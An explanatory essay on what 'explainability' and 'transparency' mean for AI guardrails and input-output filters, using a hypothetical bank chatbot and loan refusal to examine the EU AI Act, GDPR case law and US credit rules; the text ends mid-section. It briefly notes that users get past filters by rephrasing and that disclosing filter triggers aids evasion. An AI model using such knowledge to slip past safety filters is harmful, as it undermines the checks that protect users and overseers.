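# What "explainability" and "transparency" can mean for AI input-output controls, and why regulators ask for them without defining them

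## What input-output controls are, and three questions to ask about them

Input-output controls are the checks an organisation places around an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They record what goes into the model and what comes out, and they can block a message, alter it, or escalate it to a member of staff. A bank might use one check to stop customers from coaxing its website chatbot into misbehaviour, and another to stop the chatbot from sending customers abuse or invented facts. Regulators ask that systems like this be "transparent" and "explainable". The requirements they could sensibly set depend on which parts of the system a person can read, and several parts are very hard to read.

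### Learned models

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a lending program refuses everyone who earns under 20,000 euros a year, some line of code contains that number, and anyone who can read code can find it. A learned model has no such line. Its developers collect examples, such as records of several hundred thousand past loans and who repaid them, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this works in deep learning, the method behind current language models. Data passes through layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", and when the model makes a mistake in training, the algorithm changes the strengths of various connections. These strengths are called the model's weights.

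The developers' code only sets out how to combine the weights and how to adjust them, and it would be the same code if the model had turned out useless. Whatever the model uses to tell a good applicant from a bad one is in the weights. A large language model, a learned model that produces text, has billions of weights, and none is labelled. A developer can print every number, follow the arithmetic for one applicant, and still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application produces a certain output for a given input. Models that work with text are even harder to explain. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), writing at the bank Wells Fargo, point out in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that language models lack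 structured input and output, so there is no column headed "income" to point to.

Researchers disagree about how long this will last. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons in large models have one main function that a person can recognise. A preliminary audit of one language model put the share at roughly 90%. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to explain why a particular applicant got a particular score.

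### Where the controls sit

In a working system the model is one stage in a line:

message → input filter → model → output filter → reply

A filter is a control that passes or blocks a message. The input filter examines what the user wrote, and the output filter examines what the model drafted. The log is an automatic, time-stamped record of the inputs, the outputs and what each control did. A log may be incomplete, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe keeping records of either all interactions or only a sample.

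Many input-output controls, which the industry calls "guardrails", do more than pass or block text. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), a bank can reject a suspect message, censor or replace words in it, or have another language model rephrase it. If a draft reply is suspect, the bank can have the model write a new one or add qualifiers. When a message is rephrased, the model answers a question that the user never asked, and nobody who sees only the reply could tell.

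*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a complete sequence of input-output controls for models that generate video. A keyword list and a learned filter called Aegis check the prompt. After the model generates a video, another learned filter checks the frames for unsafe content, and a further control blurs any faces. When faces are blurred, the user receives an altered version of the model's video.

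### Written rules and learned filters

The keyword check in Cosmos is ordinary software. It reduces the words of the prompt to their dictionary forms, compares them with a hard-coded blocklist, and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a match. The matching word completely explains the rejection. But the check is crude, because a list containing "kill" will block a question about killing a frozen computer program and miss a politely worded threat.

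So developers also use classifiers, which are learned models that sort messages into classes such as safe and unsafe. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a system that combines classifiers with a keyword engine. The keyword engine blocks slurs, patterns that look like personal data, and known attack phrases. Three classifiers detect harmful, erotic and aggressive text, and when one of them flags a text, the system can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse. The classifier for harmful text learned from roughly 680,000 examples, about half neutral and half unsafe, rather than from a written definition of harm. The Singapore handbook adds a more elaborate type, in which a second language model checks the message or the draft against set criteria and writes a response.

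The check on an opaque model is therefore often another opaque model, and everything said above about weights applies to it too. *ThinkGuard* (2025) observes that most classifiers built on language models work in a single pass and return only a yes-or-no verdict. An organisation that gets its filter from a supplier may not even be able to inspect the weights. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as "black-box safety layers". The organisation sends text to the provider and gets a verdict back.

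This matters more because guardrails disagree about which text is unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three learned guardrails on the same sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement), but Llama-Guard agreed less with either. The comparison also covered 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these as unsafe, and for different reasons. More than two thirds of Llama-Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the way a text represents groups of people. A company that replaces one guardrail with another therefore changes what it blocks and why, even if nobody rewrites a rule.

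Some filters write out their reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of a filter on the same material, one with this written reasoning and one without, and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. The version without it needed about a hundredth of the computing power. Na cautions that current tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Still, a firm that chooses filters on accuracy and speed has good grounds to buy one that gives no reasons.

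### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a learned model to turn each loan application form and the applicant's credit history into a score from 0 to 1,000, and it refuses anyone who scores below 600. A customer applies for 12,000 euros and scores 571. The lender refuses the loan without giving a reason.

A customer who has been refused a loan writes to the lender's chat assistant, a language model with a filter on its input and another on its output. She types, "This refusal is killing me. What did I do wrong?" The input filter, a learned classifier, blocks the message, and she is told that the assistant cannot help with that request. She tries again with "Please tell me why you refused my loan," and this message passes. The assistant has her application form and knows that she was refused, but it has no access to the scoring model. It drafts the reply, "The main reason was your short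 time at your current address. If you reapply in six months, you are likely to be approved." The output filter, a written rule, replaces any sentence containing "likely to be approved" with a standard one, so the customer reads that the main reason was her short time at her address and that the lender considers every new application on its merits.

A demand that the lender explain "the system" could refer to the score, the blocked message, the draft, or the edit to the draft. The lender's staff can look up a reason only for the edit. The score did the customer the most harm, and it did not come from a control.

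### Three questions

The customer can ask three questions about the system. The first is what happened, which the log records. The second is how the lender and its suppliers built and tested the system. Answering it requires disclosure, meaning information that is true of the system as a whole and the same for every customer. The third is why the system gave this particular output, which requires an explanation. A lender can answer any one of these questions in full without answering the others.

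Suppose it hands over a perfect log. The entry for 14:02 contains her first message, the input filter's score of 0.91, the blocking threshold of 0.80, and the result, "blocked". She can now tell that a filter stopped her message and that her browser was not at fault, but not why the message scored 0.91. The word "killing" is the most likely cause, but the log records only the score. It also leaves out how often the filter makes mistakes and who tested it.

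Disclosure would help with that. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested an input filter placed in front of a small language model. The share of 720 harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. On 250 safe prompts deliberately worded to look dangerous, the share that got no answer rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. If the lender published figures like these for its own filter, the customer would learn that it stops a fair number of innocent messages, but not whether hers was one of them, or even that a filter had acted on it.

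Suppose the lender correctly explains that her short time at the address lowered her score by 40 points, and that she would otherwise have passed. That answers her question, but it doesn't show whether the lender ever tested how the model treats recent immigrants as a group, who nearly always have short address histories. It also doesn't show that the assistant's draft contained a sentence about reapplying that she never saw, which is recorded in the log.

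### Who is asking

The customer is the affected person, and she most needs an explanation she can act on. If the model used the wrong address for her, she can dispute it, and otherwise she can wait.

The EU AI Act calls a body that uses a system a deployer, and one that develops a system, or has it developed, a provider. The lender is the deployer. A deployer needs disclosure from its providers before it can offer much to anyone else. If the lender rents its input filter from a supplier that returns only verdicts, its staff know hardly more than the customer does about why her first message failed. The lender also needs its own log, or it will not notice that the filter is turning away people with ordinary complaints.

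An auditor checks the lender's system independently, so an explanation given to one customer is of little use. Auditors need the log in bulk and enough access to run their own tests, such as whether the filter blocks messages in imperfect English more often than others. A regulator watches many lenders, so it needs disclosures it can compare and the power to demand logs when someone complains. At present, regulators often have little to compare. The International AI Safety Report finds that AI developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor for emerging risks.

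These needs can conflict. An exact account of which words trigger the filter would help the customer, but it would help anyone trying to get past the filter at least as much. Users can already sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing their requests, according to the same report. The lender therefore has a good reason to show an auditor more than it shows a customer, though it can also use that reason as an excuse to show the customer very little.

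### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. If the customer's short time at her address lowered her score more than anything else did, the assistant's sentence about it was faithful, whether or not she believes it.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It can still be wrong, because people judge it by whether it sounds like a reason a lender would have.

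The assistant never had access to the scoring model, so its sentence about the address was a guess from the application form. Methods that do examine the model can also go wrong, so researchers test them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several kinds of explanation method can produce plausible-looking explanations for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Neither the customer nor the lender can tell from reading the sentence about her address whether it is faithful. Somebody has to check it against the scoring model.

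## How laws and regulators use the two words

Several official bodies have defined "explainability" for AI, but their definitions differ on who has to understand a system and what they have to understand about it. The meaning of "transparency" is even less settled. In EU law, it covers both the test results that a supplier gives a lender and the notice telling a customer that she is chatting with a machine.

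### Definitions of explainability

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) collected definitions that matter to banks and insurers and found no common one. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, published the paper, but the views in it are the authors' own.

The paper covers very different kinds of bodies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issues principles on AI. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) writes guidance for insurance regulators, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks and insurers. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table gives each body's definition as Pérez-Cruz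 and colleagues report it, followed by their own.

| Body | What explainability means | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies jointly (2021) | "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" | nobody in particular |
| OCC alone (2021) | how far the bank's staff reasonably understand the AI's decision processes and outcomes | bank staff |
| OECD | giving people easy information, so that they understand how a system arrived at an outcome | the people whom the outcome affects |
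| IAIS (2025), on "meaningful explanations" | "understandable, transparent and relevant insights" into how a system decides or predicts | nobody in particular |
| PRA (2023) | how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | nobody in particular, but the terms must suit a layperson |
| NIST (2023) | how the system made a decision | nobody in particular |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) | how far someone can explain a model's output to a human, meaning why the model produced it | "a human" |

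The OCC appears twice because it joined the other US agencies in one definition and used another in its own handbook the same year. The joint definition is about a method, while the handbook's is about what bank staff understand. A bank meets the handbook's definition even if only its data scientists understand the scoring model. That would not meet the OECD's definition, under which a refused customer also has to understand how the system reached its decision.

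None of these definitions specifies how much understanding is enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor could conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". The threshold depends on the context and on who is assessing the model.

Supervisors also demand explainability without using the word. The same paper reviewed six sets of guidance on managing model risk, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability, but many of the others require it through ordinary duties. For example, directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, and the bank's documentation must set out the model's logic and limitations.

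### Why and how

Definitions conflict most sharply over a related term, "interpretability". For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, while interpretability concerns how, and is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. They acknowledge in a footnote that NIST reverses the two. NIST uses "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

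A swap like this can turn a true sentence into a false one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that inherently interpretable models are explainable, but that the reverse does not hold. This makes sense as they use the words. Anyone who can follow a model's workings, as with a short decision tree, can also give the reason for an output, but a person may know the reason without knowing how the model works. Under NIST's definitions, the same sentence implies that anyone who knows why a model gave an output also knows how the model works, which is false of most learned filters.

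The paper's split also fits badly with the definitions it collects. The joint US definition, the OECD's, the IAIS's and NIST's all contain the word "how", and the PRA's refers to a model's workings. By the paper's test, all five definitions describe interpretability, though the bodies call it explainability. IBM, a technology company the paper also cites, distinguishes the two terms as the paper does. The authors don't keep to the split either. Two pages after drawing it, they write that the overarching requirement in existing guidance is for a model to be explainable "with regard to how it arrived at an outcome".

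The two questions are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech, which is part of the problem. The lender's customer could ask why the model refused her or how it decided to, and she would probably accept the same answer to both. An engineer would expect different answers, perhaps one sentence about her short address history for "why" and an account of how the model used several million weights to process that history for "how".

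### What the EU AI Act leaves undefined

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, originally defined 68 terms, including "deep fake", "AI literacy" and "floating-point operation", but not "transparency" or "explainability".

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not add "transparency" or "explainability" to the definitions in Article 3. They did rewrite that article's definition of "safety component", on the ground that the old one was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems fell under it, and they added definitions for two sizes of company.

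The nearest thing to a definition is in *Recital 27*. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and create no duties of their own. This one lists seven ethical principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019, including transparency, which means developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". People should also be aware that they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know what it can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights. Mondaq's *The legal implications of transparency related to artificial intelligence* quotes an earlier draft of the law that had nearly the same sentence in an article rather than a recital.

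The Act defines neither "traceability" nor "explainability", so the recital explains one undefined word, "transparency", with two others. A provider who looks elsewhere for a definition may be led back to the same word, because the IAIS describes a meaningful explanation as one that gives "transparent" insights. Researchers can't easily supply the definitions, because they use the words differently. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) studied the Act while it was still a proposal and found that it and the research field of explainable AI differ fundamentally on what transparency and explainability are.

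### Article 13: transparency for deployers

The Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems, such as the lender's scoring model, is in Article 13, although legislators have postponed its start. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a provider must make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency must also be "appropriate", judged by the other duties that providers and deployers have under the Act. The article requires that someone at the lender be able to interpret the score of 571, but it gives the refused customer nothing.

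Most of the article lists what the instructions for use must disclose. They must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured in testing, and the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must also report how the system performs on particular groups of people, so the lender might learn there how its model treats recent immigrants.

A few items in the instructions concern explaining or interpreting the output. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must give information that helps deployers interpret the output, but the law qualifies both duties with "where applicable". Without that qualification, the instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A provider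 whose scoring model has no explanation feature could still argue that the first duty does not apply, and leave that item out.

A reasonable reply is that the opening paragraph of Article 13 doesn't say "where applicable". It imposes a duty about design, so a provider can't meet it by writing honest instructions for a system that nobody can interpret. But this reply depends on what "interpret" means, and the Act doesn't define that word either. Suppose the instructions tell the lender's staff that a score below 600 signals high risk, and that about one in eight applicants who score around 571 fails to repay. The staff can now interpret the score in the sense of knowing what risk it indicates, and can use it appropriately. If "interpret" means knowing why this applicant scored 571, the instructions don't help, and the provider has to build something that can produce explanations. Recital 72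 gives some support to a more demanding reading, since it calls for designs that let deployers understand how a system works. But knowing in general how a scoring model works would still not give the lender the reason for a particular refusal.

### Article 50: telling people that AI is involved

In Article 50, "transparency" instead means disclosing that AI is being used or has produced some content. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties. Providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people exposed to them. Deployers must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public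 on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) cover these duties in about 50 pages. Their stated purpose is to reduce deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud. They are by far the most detailed official account of what "transparency" requires under the Act, but someone could follow them fully without learning how any AI system works.

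The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives an example that shows how little the duty can involve. If the lender's call centre ran software that inferred callers' emotions from their voices, the lender would have to tell callers so, but not what the software was for.

According to the same page, the duty to tell users about interactive AI doesn't apply to systems that work solely in the background, without direct contact with people. The duty clearly covers the lender's chat assistant. It probably doesn't cover the input filter, which runs behind the assistant and never converses with anyone. If so, Article 50 would give the customer a right to know that she was chatting with a machine, but not that a filter had blocked her message before it reached the assistant.

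The Commission itself uses "transparency" in two senses. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content. The Commission warns that companies that don't sign may face more questions, because there is "less transparency on how they comply with the transparency obligations". The first "transparency" means disclosure to a regulator, and the second means labelling content such as a video.

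### Sorting the provisions

The Act also requires logs (Article 12) and gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86). Articles 53 and 55 require developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to document those models. The European Commission calls these requirements transparency rules too. The table sorts all of these provisions by the customer's three questions.

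| Provision | What happened? | How did they build and test it? | Why this output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | "traceability", on one reading | capabilities and limitations; "traceability", on another reading | "explainability" |
| Article 12 | logs | no | no |
| Article 13 | how to collect and read the logs, "where relevant" | purpose, accuracy, risks, data | help with explaining output, "where applicable"; technical aids to interpreting it |
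| Article 50 | no | no | no |
| Articles 53 and 55 | no | model documentation, training data | no |
| Article 86 | no | no | an explanation of one decision |

Recital 27 touches on all three questions, and its word "traceability" fits two of them. It could mean that the lender can trace a blocked message through its log, or that a developer can trace training data back to its origin. A company could do one thoroughly and neglect the other.

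Article 13 mainly covers how a system was built and tested, and some of its requirements for explaining why the system produced an output are conditional. For logs, it only requires the provider to describe the mechanism for collecting them, so the requirement to record what happened to the customer's message has to come from Article 12.

Article 50 answers none of the questions. It requires a notice that the customer is talking to a chatbot and not a person. That fact could count as a small part of "what happened", but the notice records nothing about the conversation and is the same whether the filter blocked the customer's message or passed it.

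The European Union's July 2026 amendment deals directly with input-output controls, in a passage that uses neither of the two words. It prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system could foreseeably be misused in this way must have reasonable safeguards, and recital 12 of the amendment lists output controls, prompt guardrails and content filtering among its examples. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The test is whether the safeguards work, so a provider could pass it with a filter that nobody can explain.

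### Seven documents compared

Other documents are no more consistent than the Act. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a 2024 paper by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents against 24 criteria. The seven are the AI Act, the 2019 ethics guidelines behind recital 27, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, two international engineering standards (ISO 22989 and IEEE 7000), and two German documents (a specification from the electrical engineering association VDE and a guide from a Fraunhofer research institute).

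The criteria included whether a document defines transparency, connects it with training data, and names regulators among the people who need information. At least two authors rated each document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each criterion. When they disagreed, the wider group discussed the rating, and at least five authors took part in the decision. They marked anything they could not settle as "unclear".

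All seven documents discuss transparency, but the OECD framework and the two German documents define it unclearly or not at all. All except IEEE 7000, which covers system design in general and not only AI, connect transparency with explaining particular outputs. Most, though not ISO 22989, require a system to reveal that it is AI.

The documents differ more over who should receive the information. In all seven, transparency depends on the audience, and that audience includes end users. Only four explicitly mention testing or auditing organisations, so the other three don't explicitly cover the auditor who wants the lender's logs in bulk. Only the AI Act and the VDE specification specifically address regulators and public authorities. Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two documents have completely compatible conceptions of transparency.

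This was a pilot study of seven documents that came out of discussions about German standardisation, and the authors acknowledge that their ratings involved a good deal of judgement. They rated generously, accepting a clearly implied position as equivalent to an explicit one and allowing a definition of a closely related term, such as "explainability", to count as a definition of transparency. They do not list the AI Act among the documents that lack a clear definition, presumably because of recital 27. A stricter reader who looked only at Article 3 would have listed it.

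### One filter under two definitions

Suppose a regulator tells the lender that its input filter must be "explainable" but doesn't define the word. The lender's staff replace "killing" with "upsetting" in the customer's blocked message and run it through the filter again. The score falls from 0.91 to 0.12, far below the blocking threshold. They then put "killing" into a dozen other harmless complaints, and the filter blocks most of them.

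The staff can now tell the customer that the filter blocked her message because of the word "killing", and that it would have let a milder word through. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list it as a method for explaining models whose workings nobody can read. By their definition, the filter is explainable, at least to some extent.

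NIST's definition requires an account of how the filter made the decision. The staff can explain in outline that the filter turns the text into numbers, combines them with its weights, and compares the resulting score with a threshold. But that outline applies equally to every message the filter receives. Nobody at the lender can trace how the weights turned this sentence into 0.91, so the filter doesn't meet the definition. The staff did achieve what NIST would call interpretability. A supplier who had promised an "interpretable" filter would have kept the promise in NIST's sense, but not in the sense that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use.

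The lender's lawyers might instead use the joint US definition, which refers to how an "AI approach" uses inputs to produce outputs. They could argue that the outline describes such an approach. On that reading, almost any filter would meet the definition, including one that blocks messages for bad reasons.

The result can decide whether a company may use a filter at all. The guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed in 2025 differs on models rented from a supplier. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates required firms to consider a third-party model unfit for purpose if they did not fully understand it. US guidance from 2011 let a bank rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output, much as the lender's staff did with "killing". Japan's regulator accepted that a firm might have to validate such a model on the best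 information available. If these supervisors counted a chat filter as a model, a bank that did not fully understand its rented filter would have had to drop it in the Emirates but could have kept it in the United States or Japan.

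## What the law accepts as an explanation of one decision

Some older privacy and lending laws are more definite than the AI Act because they entitle an individual to reasons for a particular decision. When that person complains that the reasons were inadequate, a court or regulator has to decide what would have been enough.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 15, that person can ask the "controller", the organisation responsible for using their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law mentions a right to an "explanation" only in recital 71, which isn't binding.

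In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that Article 15 of the GDPR doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of a specific decision. They distinguished a system's general functionality, such as the types of data it considers, from the reasons for one decision, such as how much each item counted against one applicant. In their view, Article 15 gives people only a "right to be informed" about general functionality. They also pointed out that an earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which legislators seemed to have left out of the final articles on purpose.

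Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied later that year that a right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is meaningful if a person without technical training can use it, at a minimum to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also rejected the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data could work out why she was refused.

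That last argument is weaker than it looks, since neither side thought the GDPR required a complete account. A lender could truthfully list every factor in its model and leave the customer with no idea which one had led it to reject her application. Selbst and Powles thought such a list would hardly count as an explanation. So the disagreement was about what "meaningful" required, and a court had to decide.

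### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a phone company that refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. The company turned her down because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

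An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough to understand her score. The firm told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had complied. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied an assessment, and the phone company had made the refusal. But the Court had already ruled on a similar division of roles in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on that ruling, a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court therefore treated the score as the automated decision, because otherwise neither company would have had to follow the rules on such decisions.

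In CK's case, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. Its main argument was that the right's purpose is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and they can't do that properly unless they understand the reasons. This was largely Selbst and Powles's position. The Court also relied on recital 71 to interpret the binding article, although Wachter and colleagues had stressed that the recital itself was not binding.

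An expert in Vienna had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula behind her score, along with her value for each factor. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", and can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated.

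The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, had already proposed such explanations as a way to deal with the GDPR, so two of the three scholars who had denied the right had also helped propose a way to satisfy it. The Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory or say that one would always be enough.

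The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used "and how". The matching paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data. A company could cite this difference to justify sending only a list of data, but it would still have to explain the procedure and principles it used to get from the data to the result.

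Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company can't decide this for itself and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A secrecy claim should matter less if the company doesn't need to hand over its formula.

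### Principal reasons in US credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, publishes the official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

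The reasons can be very short. A lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". She might guess that the lender wanted a longer stay, but with a factor such as "number of accounts" she could easily guess wrong.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose its reasons in more than one way. It can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose that the hypothetical lender's model awards separate points for each factor, and that two of them look like this:

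| Factor | Customer's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| Existing debt | 90 | 115 | 145 |

Compared with people who just passed, the customer lost 40 points on her address and 25 on her debt, so the address comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 45 points on her address and 55 on her debt, so the debt comes first. A notice with four reasons would probably include both. But the two methods could produce different lists in a model with dozens of factors, and either list would comply.

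Both methods also rely on the model giving separate points for each factor, as traditional scorecards do. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate each factor's share of the score with a separate technique.

### The withdrawn guidance

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Selbst and Powles had similarly argued that, under the GDPR, companies can't lawfully use a technology that can't provide what the law requires.

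Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and lenders were tempted to tick the nearest one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the bureau, in a second circular that year, told lenders not to rely on the list if its reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused credit.

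The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it now wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It also said its guidance had often gone beyond the law, but did not cite either circular as an example.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty is in Regulation B and its commentary. An appendix to the regulation also contains much of what the second circular said. The copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still says that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if it did not actually use that factor. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows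 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes. So lenders have no new exemption, even though the explicit warning that complexity is no excuse is gone.

Colorado is adding a different kind of duty. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could spot a wrong address, but a complete list of data wouldn't tell her which items led to the denial.

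### Two newer European rights

The GDPR's rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee at the lender seriously reviewed each score before refusing anyone, these rules might not give the customer a right to an explanation. Two newer laws partly fill that gap.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it gives customers a right to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing. They can also ask for human intervention and have the decision reviewed. The explanation should cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the wording resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation should contain,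 though not everyone agrees.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. When a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it may add little for credit decisions.

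Article 86 also concerns the decision more than the model. If an employee refused the customer after reading her score and bank statements, the lender would have to tell her what part the score played and what else counted. It might not have to explain why the score was 571, unless a court decides that the reasons for the score are among the "main elements".

### Three letters to the customer

Suppose the lender writes to the customer it refused, and considers three versions of the letter.

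One version contains the formula: "Your score is the output of our model. We attach its 4.2 million weights." This fails under the Court's ruling because the customer can't use it to understand or contest the decision, and under Regulation B because it gives no reasons. A short table of points for ten factors might do better in Europe, since the Court objected to complex formulas, not to all use of numbers.

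Another version is a generic statement such as "You did not reach the qualifying score on our credit scoring system." Regulation B specifically rules out this kind of statement. The statement also fails under the GDPR because it doesn't identify the data or explain how the lender used them.

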